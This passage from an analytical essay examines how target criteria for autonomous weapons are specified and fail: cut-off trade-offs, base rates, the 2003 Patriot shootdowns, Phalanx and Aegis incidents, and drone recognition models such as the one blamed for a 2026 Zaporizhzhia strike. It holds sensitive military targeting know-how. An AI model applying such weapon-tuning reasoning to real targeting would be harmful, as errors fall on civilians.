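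Lutz traced most of these faults to people who had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of those safety-related errors, the requirement was missing. Faults in the connections between components usually came from poor communication between the software developers and another team, such as the systems engineers. The programmers often had incomplete information about the hardware and made mistaken assumptions about its surroundings.

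This is good evidence that careful professionals misunderstand requirements, and that the consequences can be serious. The errors Lutz studied were all found before the software was in use, which shows that testing can catch many of these misunderstandings. But testing didn't catch everything on later missions. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complicated projects keep discovering requirements after deployment.

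Lutz recommended more informal conversation between teams, because a programmer who can ask a systems engineer what a phrase means has less need to guess. Programmers working on a weapon would also have reason to ask its future operators and a military lawyer.

### Where to set the cut-off

Some choices remain even when everyone understands the requirement the same way. Suppose the drone's software scores each vehicle from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles an enemy vehicle, and the drone attacks if the score reaches a cut-off. The engineers test the software on 100 enemy vehicles and 900 civilian ones (all numbers here are invented).

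| Cut-off | Enemy vehicles attacked | Enemy vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles attacked | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 45 | 95.0% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 9 | 97.6% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 1 | 95.9% |

The requirement, "engage hostile vehicles", gives no reason to prefer one row to another. An engineer would probably choose 0.7, which gives the largest number of correct decisions. That choice treats an attack on a civilian vehicle as exactly as bad as a missed enemy vehicle, even though it sounds neutral.

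To see what else she could have chosen, let w be the number of missed enemy vehicles that would be as bad as one attacked civilian vehicle. The cost of a cut-off is then

missed enemy vehicles + w × attacked civilian vehicles

Let w be the number of missed enemy vehicles that would be as bad as one attack on a civilian vehicle. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the drone miss 10 more enemy vehicles and spare 36 more civilian ones, which is worthwhile if w is more than 10/36, or about 0.28. Raising it again to 0.9 makes the drone miss 25 more and spare 8 more, which is worthwhile if w is more than 25/8, or about 3.1. The engineer's choice of 0.7 is right only for someone who would accept an attack on one civilian vehicle to avoid missing four enemy ones. Many commanders would refuse that trade, and a lawyer might object to weighing civilian vehicles against enemy ones at all. The drone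 will still have some cut-off, and the engineer will choose it if nobody above her does.

The proportion of attacks that hit civilians also depends on the mix of traffic. If the drone flies over a road with 10 enemy vehicles and 990 civilian ones, and makes errors at the same rates as in the test, a cut-off of 0.7 would lead it to attack about 8 or 9 enemy vehicles and 10 civilian ones. More than half of its attacks would hit civilians.

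The cut-off is only one of many such choices in building a model. In *Subjectivity in the Creation of Machine Learning Models* (2021), Mary Cummings and Songpo Li built statistical models and neural networks from road accident data and identified twelve points at which the analyst had to make a subjective judgement. Different judgements led to inconsistent conclusions about which factors mattered most. The study doesn't show how much such choices would change a weapon's behaviour, because its models were for transport analysts. But a weapon's developers must also decide which data to use, how to prepare them and what kind of model to train, and a requirement written in ordinary language will rarely specify these choices.

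### Formal specification

A formal specification states requirements in mathematical logic, in which every expression has exactly one meaning. Lutz recommended using one alongside the ordinary text. Formal specification can reveal ambiguity even in rules meant for machines. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a road transport regulation that computers are supposed to enforce automatically, finds it ambiguous, and rewrites parts of it in logic.

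Take the rule "never attack a vehicle known to be friendly". Let F be the list of friendly vehicles in the drone's memory. An engineer could write the rule, together with the cut-off, in either of these ways:

- A: attack x only if score(x) ≥ 0.7 and x is not in F.
- B: attack x only if score(x) ≥ 0.7, x is not in F, and F is less than 60 seconds old.

Both are reasonable translations of the English. But if the drone restarts and no list arrives, F is empty. No vehicle is in an empty list, so A permits an attack on any friendly vehicle that scores at least 0.7, whereas B forbids all attacks until a list arrives. The difference is easy to miss in English, but whoever writes the formula has to consider it.

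When requirements are written in formal logic, engineers can sometimes use software to prove that a program obeys a requirement for every possible input, which even a million tests could not establish. They can also search for contradictions between requirements. For example, one rule might require an attack on any vehicle that fires, while another forbids attacks near clinics. A checking tool can produce the case of a vehicle firing from beside a clinic, and the engineers can then ask officials which rule should prevail.

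But a proof that the program obeys A is no evidence that A was the right rule. The proof compares one formal text with another, and neither contains what the officials wanted. The formula also refers to a list in memory, not to the vehicles on the road, so it protects an allied truck only if somebody has put the truck on the list. Domain assumptions are needed here too, to connect what is in the machine with what is in the world. Similarly, "score(x) ≥ 0.7" is exact, but a vehicle with a score of 0.7 isn't necessarily hostile.

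Two people can find a wrong rule by formalising the requirement separately and comparing the results. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that did this and used mathematical techniques to find and repair faults in the specifications before anyone wrote the programs. The comparison would have exposed the problem of the empty list if one engineer had written A and the other B, but not if both had written A because neither had thought that the list might fail to arrive.

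## Target criteria written by hand: the Patriot and ship-defence guns

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has used written conditions of this kind since the early 1980s to classify objects on its radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft after their computers falsely reported enemy missiles. A crew was in charge both times, but nobody meant to fire when the American aircraft was shot down.

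### How a track gets its class

Air-defence crews call the computer's running record of one moving object a track. For each track, a rule-based system such as the Patriot goes through roughly these steps:

1. The radar measures the object's position repeatedly, and the computer works out its speed, height and path.
2. Rules compare those figures with stored profiles of aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.
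3. The system sends an IFF challenge and records whether a valid reply comes back.
4. The computer gives the track a class and a priority, which generally rises as the time to impact shrinks, and shows the operators a symbol.
5. The system either recommends firing or fires.

The last step, firing, depends on the system's mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the broad definition. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

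A hypothetical rule shows how the second and third steps can go wrong. Suppose the computer classes a track as an anti-radiation missile if it flies at 200 metres per second or more, is descending, is on course to pass within two kilometres of the battery, and has sent no friendly reply. A fighter with a broken IFF set, slowing to 250 metres per second as it descends towards an airfield behind the battery, meets all four conditions. Raising the minimum speed to 500 metres per second would spare the fighter, but the battery would then ignore any slower anti-radiation missile.

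A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weaker evidence that an object is hostile. The object may be a missile, an enemy aircraft, or a friendly aircraft with a fault or the wrong codes. A rule that treats a missing reply as evidence of a threat relies on the domain assumption that friendly aircraft reply.

### Where the automatic mode came from

According to Hawley, a contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war. The Patriot works much lower, where the sky is cluttered and the computer is more likely to mistake one thing for another. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the Patriot's rules were too brittle to run unsupervised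 against aircraft. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. They hit no friendly aircraft, although Hawley heard of close calls, and the Army came home confident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but by his account it achieved nothing.

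### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The IFF challenge got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Their missile hit the Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

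The board found that the criteria in the Patriot's computer were "very broad", because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's descent fitted the criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

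The aircraft's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The crew did not know their IFF was broken, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without it.

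The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. Nobody knows whether the Tornado's faulty set would have answered a Mode 1 challenge, but the board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

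US Central Command gave a narrower account, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and finding no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. But the jet's safety depended on that reply only because the other criteria were loose enough to fit a jet coming in to land.

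### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar, and nobody was hurt, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. The Patriot did not fire, so this time the pilot made the identification error, presumably assuming that a friendly radar would not lock on to a friendly jet.

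That assumption was poor. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars locked on to planes so often that pilots feared flying in airspace the Patriots covered. Little has been published about why this particular radar locked on.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

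On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the computer to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track, known as a ghost track.

The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby had kept them from firing, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

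The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. It reached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He had been on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The design deserves much of the blame. The word "ready" meant something very different in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode, and the standby procedure, adopted as a safeguard, depended on an officer not confusing the two meanings.

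### How often the Patriot was wrong

*Machine Failing* counts all three incidents and gets 3 of the Patriot's 12 engagements, or 25 percent. The three include the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired at the aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only the occasions when American Patriots fired, and gets 2 of 11, or 18 percent. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably successful, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

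Either percentage makes the classification rules sound worse than they were. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and had some 60 Patriot fire units. If every sortie had passed every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two fatal mistakes would be a rate of less than one in a million. The real number of chances was lower, but the board also puts it in the millions. Because there were so many friendly aircraft and only nine enemy missiles, even a very low error rate made mistaken firings a large share of the total.

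A test with a few thousand tracks would probably not have shown an error this rare. People could also easily have rejected a design for its false alarms in peacetime, but accepted the same design in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the conditions of 2003.

### Separating the causes

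The three incidents had different causes, so no single repair would have prevented them all.

| Possible cause | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Yes | Not known | No, the computer reported a ballistic missile |
| Missing or unreliable IFF | Yes, a fault in the aircraft and codes missing at the battery | Possibly, but the details are not public | Not decisive, since the track was false |
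| Ghost track | No | No | Yes |
| Little time to decide | About one minute | The pilot fired, not the Patriot | The launch was automatic, leaving only the chance to abort |
| Crew cut off from the wider air picture | Yes | Not known | A misunderstanding between headquarters and batteries |

Faulty requirements and development explain a good deal of this. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Hawley (2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot confusing one class of object with another. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. *Machine Failing* argues that accidents result from development that excludes users, and it treats these known, unrepaired faults as its best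 evidence in the Patriot case.

The same evidence also counts against the people who used the system. The Army could have warned crews about misclassification without changing any code. Its own board of inquiry considered the Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air. Hawley adds that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and taught them drills by rote.

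Training has limits. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for such a job would be.

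Normal accidents theory, in which accidents result from unforeseen interactions in complex systems, fits the ghost track best, as *Machine Failing* concedes. Hawley also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", but he says they had been waiting to happen since the Army came to rely on automatic mode. These views are compatible. Specialists could predict that the Patriot would sooner or later report a missile that was not there and that a crew would believe it, but not when this would happen or which aircraft would be involved.

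The requirements explanation is strongest for the Tornado, because criteria written to match Iraq's weapons would probably have saved it even with the same crew and broken IFF. Such criteria would not have helped the F/A-18. In that case, better software might have removed the ghost track, and a clear display of the firing mode might have stopped the order. Better training might have helped in either case, but only by getting people to overrule the computer within about a minute.

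### What the Army and Air Force changed

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, first responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed the Air Force's specific approval, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction led to no losses.

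The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving aircraft safe return corridors, connecting air-defence systems better, and giving operators more control. The RAF's commander wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The commander's two changes would address the domain assumption directly, because they would alert a crew when their aircraft had stopped replying to IFF challenges.

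By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught operators to question its classifications. But courses were not much longer, and crews still moved on before mastering the work. Similar misclassifications still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

A related problem may have caused Ukraine's loss of an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, during a Russian attack in August 2024. Portfolio's *Incidens történt* (2025) relays a report that a Patriot shot the jet down. According to this report, the United States had switched off Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, before delivering the battery in April 2023, partly because nobody then expected Ukraine to fly Western jets. Neither government has confirmed the report, and *F-16 fighter jet in Ukraine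 unlikely shot down by 'friendly fire'* (Hodunova, 2024) cites two senior American officials who doubted that a Patriot was responsible. If the report is right, the battery was set up on an assumption that held only until the F-16s arrived.

### Guns that fire at what approaches

The Phalanx gun has even less time than the Patriot because it fires at missiles in the last seconds of their approach. Its rules are therefore mostly about how the target moves, and they include no check on what lies behind it.

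On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions off Kuwait, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. During a missile alarm the Missouri released chaff, clouds of reflective material that draw radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, one of which went through a thin bulkhead and an empty guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

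The Pentagon's account, in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, says that the gun "malfunctioned" but does not name a broken part, and it places the burst during a real Iraqi missile attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, during a false alarm set off by smoke from an oil well, and says the gun locked on to the chaff. Chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, so the Phalanx may well have applied its rules correctly to the wrong object.

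The second incident took place on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder with its Phalanx while the aircraft was towing a gunnery target. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri picked them up. Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reports that Japan's naval chief attributed the loss to human error and ruled out mechanical failure. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the official investigation found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for missing the mistake.

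This is a clearer case of a gun working properly but firing at the wrong object. A gun that selects targets by radar and motion has little basis for choosing a towed target over the aircraft pulling it. The exercise was safe only if the Intruder was out of the way when the gun became free to fire, and the officer was responsible for making sure it was.

### Aegis and the commander's settings

Aegis, the combat system of the USS Vincennes and many later warships, lets the crew write more of the targeting rule. They enter short conditions, called doctrine statements, that combine features such as speed, height, distance, direction and IFF response. They also choose whether the system alerts the operators, prepares an engagement for approval, or fires by itself when a track meets those conditions. Before sailing past a hostile coast, for instance, a captain might allow automatic fire only at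 fast, low objects coming from the landward side, then cancel that permission once the ship is back among friendly aircraft.

The RAF board wanted the Patriot's criteria adjusted in this way, to fit the enemy at hand instead of every missile on the market. With Aegis, the programmers still decide which features a condition can mention and how the computer measures them, but the commander sets the values and decides whether a person must approve each shot. Somebody who knows where the ship is can then correct a false assumption about local air traffic in minutes.

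In exchange, the commander takes over part of the engineer's work and, with it, the risk of writing a bad rule. Several rules may apply to the same track, and a crew at sea has much less time than a test team to find out how they combine. The commander also depends on the same inputs as the programmers did.

The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the carrier group. The commanding officer decided to fire; Aegis did not engage automatically. Both aviators ejected in time, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation.

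This closely resembles what happened in 2003. The ship's IFF and Link 16 connection had been failing on and off, and the watch team did not know that IFF was down. Its radar coverage had been reduced while a helicopter landed. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan the group's attack on the Houthis the day before, 21 December. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

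The investigators still held the commanding officer responsible, because other information available to him showed that the decision was wrong. That is a fair standard for a commander who can set the rules and refuse permission to fire. But he could not have written a sound rule about IFF replies without knowing that the equipment had stopped receiving them. A condition such as "hold fire if IFF is down" works only if the engineers have built in a reliable way to detect the failure.

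## Target criteria learned from data

An Aegis captain who sets a rule about speed and height can read it back before switching it on, but nobody can read the criterion a camera drone has learned from labelled pictures. People still determine what the drone will attack through their choice of pictures and settings, but these choices also have unintended effects.

### From pictures to a target profile

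The Swedish company Scaleout makes recognition software for small drones. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes one system in unusual detail. A drone searches snowy ground at a test site in Karlskoga for three classes of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles.

Choosing the classes is the step most like writing a requirement. A detector with only these three classes has no way to report an ambulance. When an ambulance comes into view, either all three scores stay low and the software ignores it, or one score is high and the software reports it as, say, a command vehicle. The developers chose the classes without deciding how an ambulance would score.

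People then collect and label pictures. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Labellers have to decide what each label covers. If they label burnt-out launchers as launchers, a drone may destroy itself attacking a wreck, though no official asked for that. The labellers need not be specialists. Ultralytics, which supplies the model design that Scaleout uses, describes a system that guides people in the field through labelling the important frames.

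Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, written θ, to make the average error on the labelled pictures as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(f_θ(picture), label)

Here n is the number of pictures, f_θ gives the model's score for a picture, and the loss grows as the score gets further from the label. Nothing in the formula describes a launcher. If every launcher in the pictures stands on snow and every civilian lorry stands on asphalt, a model that responds to snow can achieve as low a loss as one that responds to launchers.

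The score at which the drone acts is a separate setting, with the trade-off between missed and wrongly attacked vehicles described earlier. The score is easy to misread as a probability. A score of 0.8 can be taken to mean that four in five vehicles with that score are launchers only if somebody has confirmed this on vehicles like those the drone will meet.

The model also has to fit on the weapon. Scaleout's drone flies at about 20 metres per second, and the company wants each picture processed within 30 milliseconds, during which the drone travels 60 centimetres. It therefore uses a very small model, about 10.7 megabytes, on a cheap computer board called the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. A larger model could probably tell more vehicles apart, but it would be slower or need a heavier computer. The engineers chose the board without anyone choosing which distinctions the small model would fail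 to learn.

A wrong class can also put the target in the wrong place. The drone has no depth sensor, so it works out distance from the size that a vehicle of the recognised class ought to have:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the picture

If a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and a van 2 metres tall appears 10 pixels tall, the van is 200 metres away. If the model misclassifies the van as a launcher 4 metres tall, the drone calculates a distance of 400 metres. When Scaleout's software classified its targets correctly and combined many frames, its estimates were accurate to within one or two metres.

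When several targets are in view, the drone ranks them with a weighted formula and pursues the highest-ranked one. People set the weights before the flight. The ranking changes as new detections arrive, so the drone can switch to another vehicle without anyone's approval.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and had no radio link to them afterwards. The drone missed the station, hit an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives this account, drawing on a New York Times investigation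 published on 24 August.

Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this drone and other Molniya drones, and concluded that this drone's software had chosen what to hit, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The evidence is stronger for some parts of their conclusion than for others.

| Question | What investigators observed or recovered | What they inferred |
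|---|---|---|
| Was anyone steering? | No radio signals from the group; cameras on the drones but no antennas for reaching an operator | The drones flew without a pilot |
| Did software choose the target? | An unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin module with terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack | The drone picked its final target near the station |
| What was it aiming at? | Propane tanks among the objects its developers had trained it to recognise | Probably the station's propane tanks |
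| Why did it miss? | An impact on a nearby building | The drone failed to fly round the building |

The second row matters most in judging whether this was an autonomous weapon. The code is much better evidence of that than the missing antennas, because a drone without antennas could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

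Accounts differ on which drone the code came from. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said the readable module was in the drone that struck the city, whereas The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* places the modules in the wreckage of other drones. The newspaper's reporters saw modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. The published evidence also does not include a record of what the software selected in the last seconds.

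All the physical evidence also comes from one side in the war. Even so, the readable code, the radio silence and the similar drones are consistent with one another, and this drone was probably choosing its own target. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

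It is much less clear that the recognition model made a mistake. Operators chose the petrol station, and developers chose propane tanks as a class of target. Local authorities quoted by Rzeczpospolita say that the Russian drones' targets in the area included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military objects. The model may have found a tank, as its developers intended, and the drone may then have hit a wall on the way to it. The same could have happened if an operator had picked out the tank.

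Even if the drone had flown better, it might not have spared anyone, because an explosion among propane tanks at a petrol station can kill many people. A propane tank looks much the same beside a shop as at a military depot, so a profile built from its appearance has the same weakness as the Harpy's library of radar signals. An operator with a video link might have noticed the people nearby and turned the drone away, but these operators gave up that option before launch.

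### When most alarms are false

A recognition model can also cause harm by picking the wrong object. This can happen often where enemy vehicles are rare, even if the model's test results are excellent. Suppose a district has 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military, and the model finds 95 percent of the military vehicles but wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones. On average, it flags 9.5 military vehicles (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 civilian ones (0.02 × 990), so only about a third of the 29.3 flagged vehicles are military.

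The model is still right about 98 percent of the vehicles. That figure is high because it gets credit for ignoring hundreds of civilian vehicles, while the people in a flagged vehicle need to know how often a flag is wrong. If p is the proportion of vehicles that are military, the proportion of flagged vehicles that are military is

0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

The same software gives very different results as p changes:

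| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

The first row could describe a test range or a road right behind the front, and the last row could describe a provincial town. A buyer who saw only the first row would have little reason to worry. The developers would have to cut false alarms from 2 percent of civilian vehicles to about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, to make 95 percent of the flagged vehicles military in the district with 10 military vehicles.

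The commander can influence p by choosing where and when to use the weapon. Confining it to a closed military road may help more than months of work on the model, provided the road really is closed.

A drone recording video at 30 frames per second checks a vehicle 300 times in ten seconds, and each check is another chance for error. Suppose a civilian van has a 0.1 percent chance of crossing the threshold in any one frame and that the frames are independent. The chance that it crosses at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 percent. The true figure would be lower because real frames resemble one another. Software can also require several detections before acting, but someone has to decide how many. A test that counts errors per frame will not show how many vans the drone would attack.

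### Conditions missing from the pictures

The table is accurate only if the rates of 95 and 2 percent hold wherever the drone flies. For a learned criterion, this requires the main domain assumption that the scenes the drone encounters resemble the pictures used in training. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, rejects that assumption for his own kind of product, saying in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city.

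Scaleout had some similar trouble at Karlskoga, where heavy fog and low-contrast snow challenged its detection models. The company reports that the drone kept pursuing when detections dropped out, and it gives measurements of position error and processing time. It does not give the rate of missed or mistaken vehicles in the fog, which a buyer would need in place of the 95 or the 2.

More varied pictures would help, but they are hard to collect in war. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, attributes this to battlefields that are harsh, changeable and full of people trying to deceive the sensors. A large collection can also have gaps. Pilots mostly film what they mean to attack, so half a million hours of combat video may show many tanks but few school buses, and all of it comes from one war.

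Developers can fill some gaps in training data with computer-generated scenes. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes how Scaleout has joined with a French company, AI Verse, to combine such pictures with learning in the field. The developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone may have used a similar method. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that they had trained it in virtual reality. Artificial scenes can be made to show a tank in any weather, but they include only the kinds of weather, clutter and damage that somebody thought to program.

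In *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR's report on the subject, Holland Michel (2021) calls the resulting failures inevitable and impossible to anticipate. This seems too strong for some of them. Scaleout's engineers could foresee that fog would be a problem, and they could have told the drone's user not to fly in it. But they could not predict which snowdrift or lorry the model would mistake for a launcher on a particular morning.

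Gaps in the data also make a system err more often in some cases than in others. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Bruun suggest using "bias" to mean systematically skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour. They trace it to society, data processing and algorithm development, and the way people use the system.

Suppose fighters in the training videos usually drove pickup trucks. In the invented district, the model might then flag 12 percent of the 130 civilian pickups and 0.5 percent of the other 860 civilian vehicles. That is about 16 pickups and 4 other vehicles, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 2 percent. The farmers and builders who drive pickups would bear nearly four-fifths of the mistakes, and a test report that gave only the overall rate would not show this.

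Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that such bias can affect compliance with the rules of distinction and proportionality, and especially with the duty to take precautions. The last point is persuasive because precautions depend on what the user knows. A commander needs to know about the pickups to keep the weapon away from farms, and can't learn about them from the 2 percent figure alone.

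### Different models with the same score

Even if the scenes never changed, the training pictures might not determine what the model responds to. Suppose every tank in the collection has tracks and a long gun barrel, and no other vehicle has either. One model learns to respond to tracks and another to barrels. Both classify every test picture correctly, because the test pictures come from the same collection. In the field, a weapon using the first model attacks a bulldozer, and one using the second attacks a lorry carrying a long pipe.

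Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google gave the standard demonstration in 2020, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, such as those that set the model's starting values. The models in a group did almost equally well on ordinary test pictures but differed much more on tests of particular weaknesses, which used, for example, pixelated photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

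In Zave and Jackson's terms, the pictures and labels act as the specification, and more than one criterion satisfies it. A random number determines which one the weapon learns. Adding another million pictures of the same kind would not help, since the tanks in them would also have both tracks and barrels. Developers need pictures that distinguish the two criteria, such as pictures of bulldozers and of lorries with pipes, and they have to think of the criteria first. This is harder than checking a written rule, where an engineer can see the word "tracks".

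The argument also applies to newer models, which recognise ordinary objects far better than the 2020 models did. A very capable model trained only on tanks with both features would still have no example to show which feature mattered, although one that had already learned about bulldozers from other pictures would have an advantage. The small models that fit on cheap drones have less room for such general knowledge.

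### Models that change after delivery

One response to fog, new camouflage and other surprises is to retrain the model during the campaign. Scaleout's system does this with federated learning. Each ground station trains a copy of the model on its own unit's pictures and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The system combines these changes into a new common model and sends it to all the stations. Raw video stays with the unit that recorded it, and each update is small enough to send over a poor connection.

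Hellander wants to release several versions in a single day or operation. A unit that meets a new kind of camouflage in the morning could then improve every other unit's drones by the afternoon. That would be an advantage over the Patriot, whose known classification faults remained after years of tests and upgrades.

People in the field would in effect be revising the target profile each time they labelled pictures. In the usual form of federated learning, a station's influence on the common model grows with the number of examples it supplies. If one battalion contributes 9,000 pictures and another contributes 1,000, the first has nine times the weight, even if its pictures are no more typical of where the drones will fly next. Destroying a civilian lorry also does not by itself produce a corrected label, and if the munition's operators record the strike as a hit on a launcher, the next model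 learns from their error.

Underspecification makes frequent updates riskier, because each new version may reach the same score with a different criterion. A drone that correctly ignored bulldozers before an update might not ignore them afterwards. Retesting every version against a fixed set of difficult pictures would catch some of these changes, but it would also delay updates that are meant to be quick.

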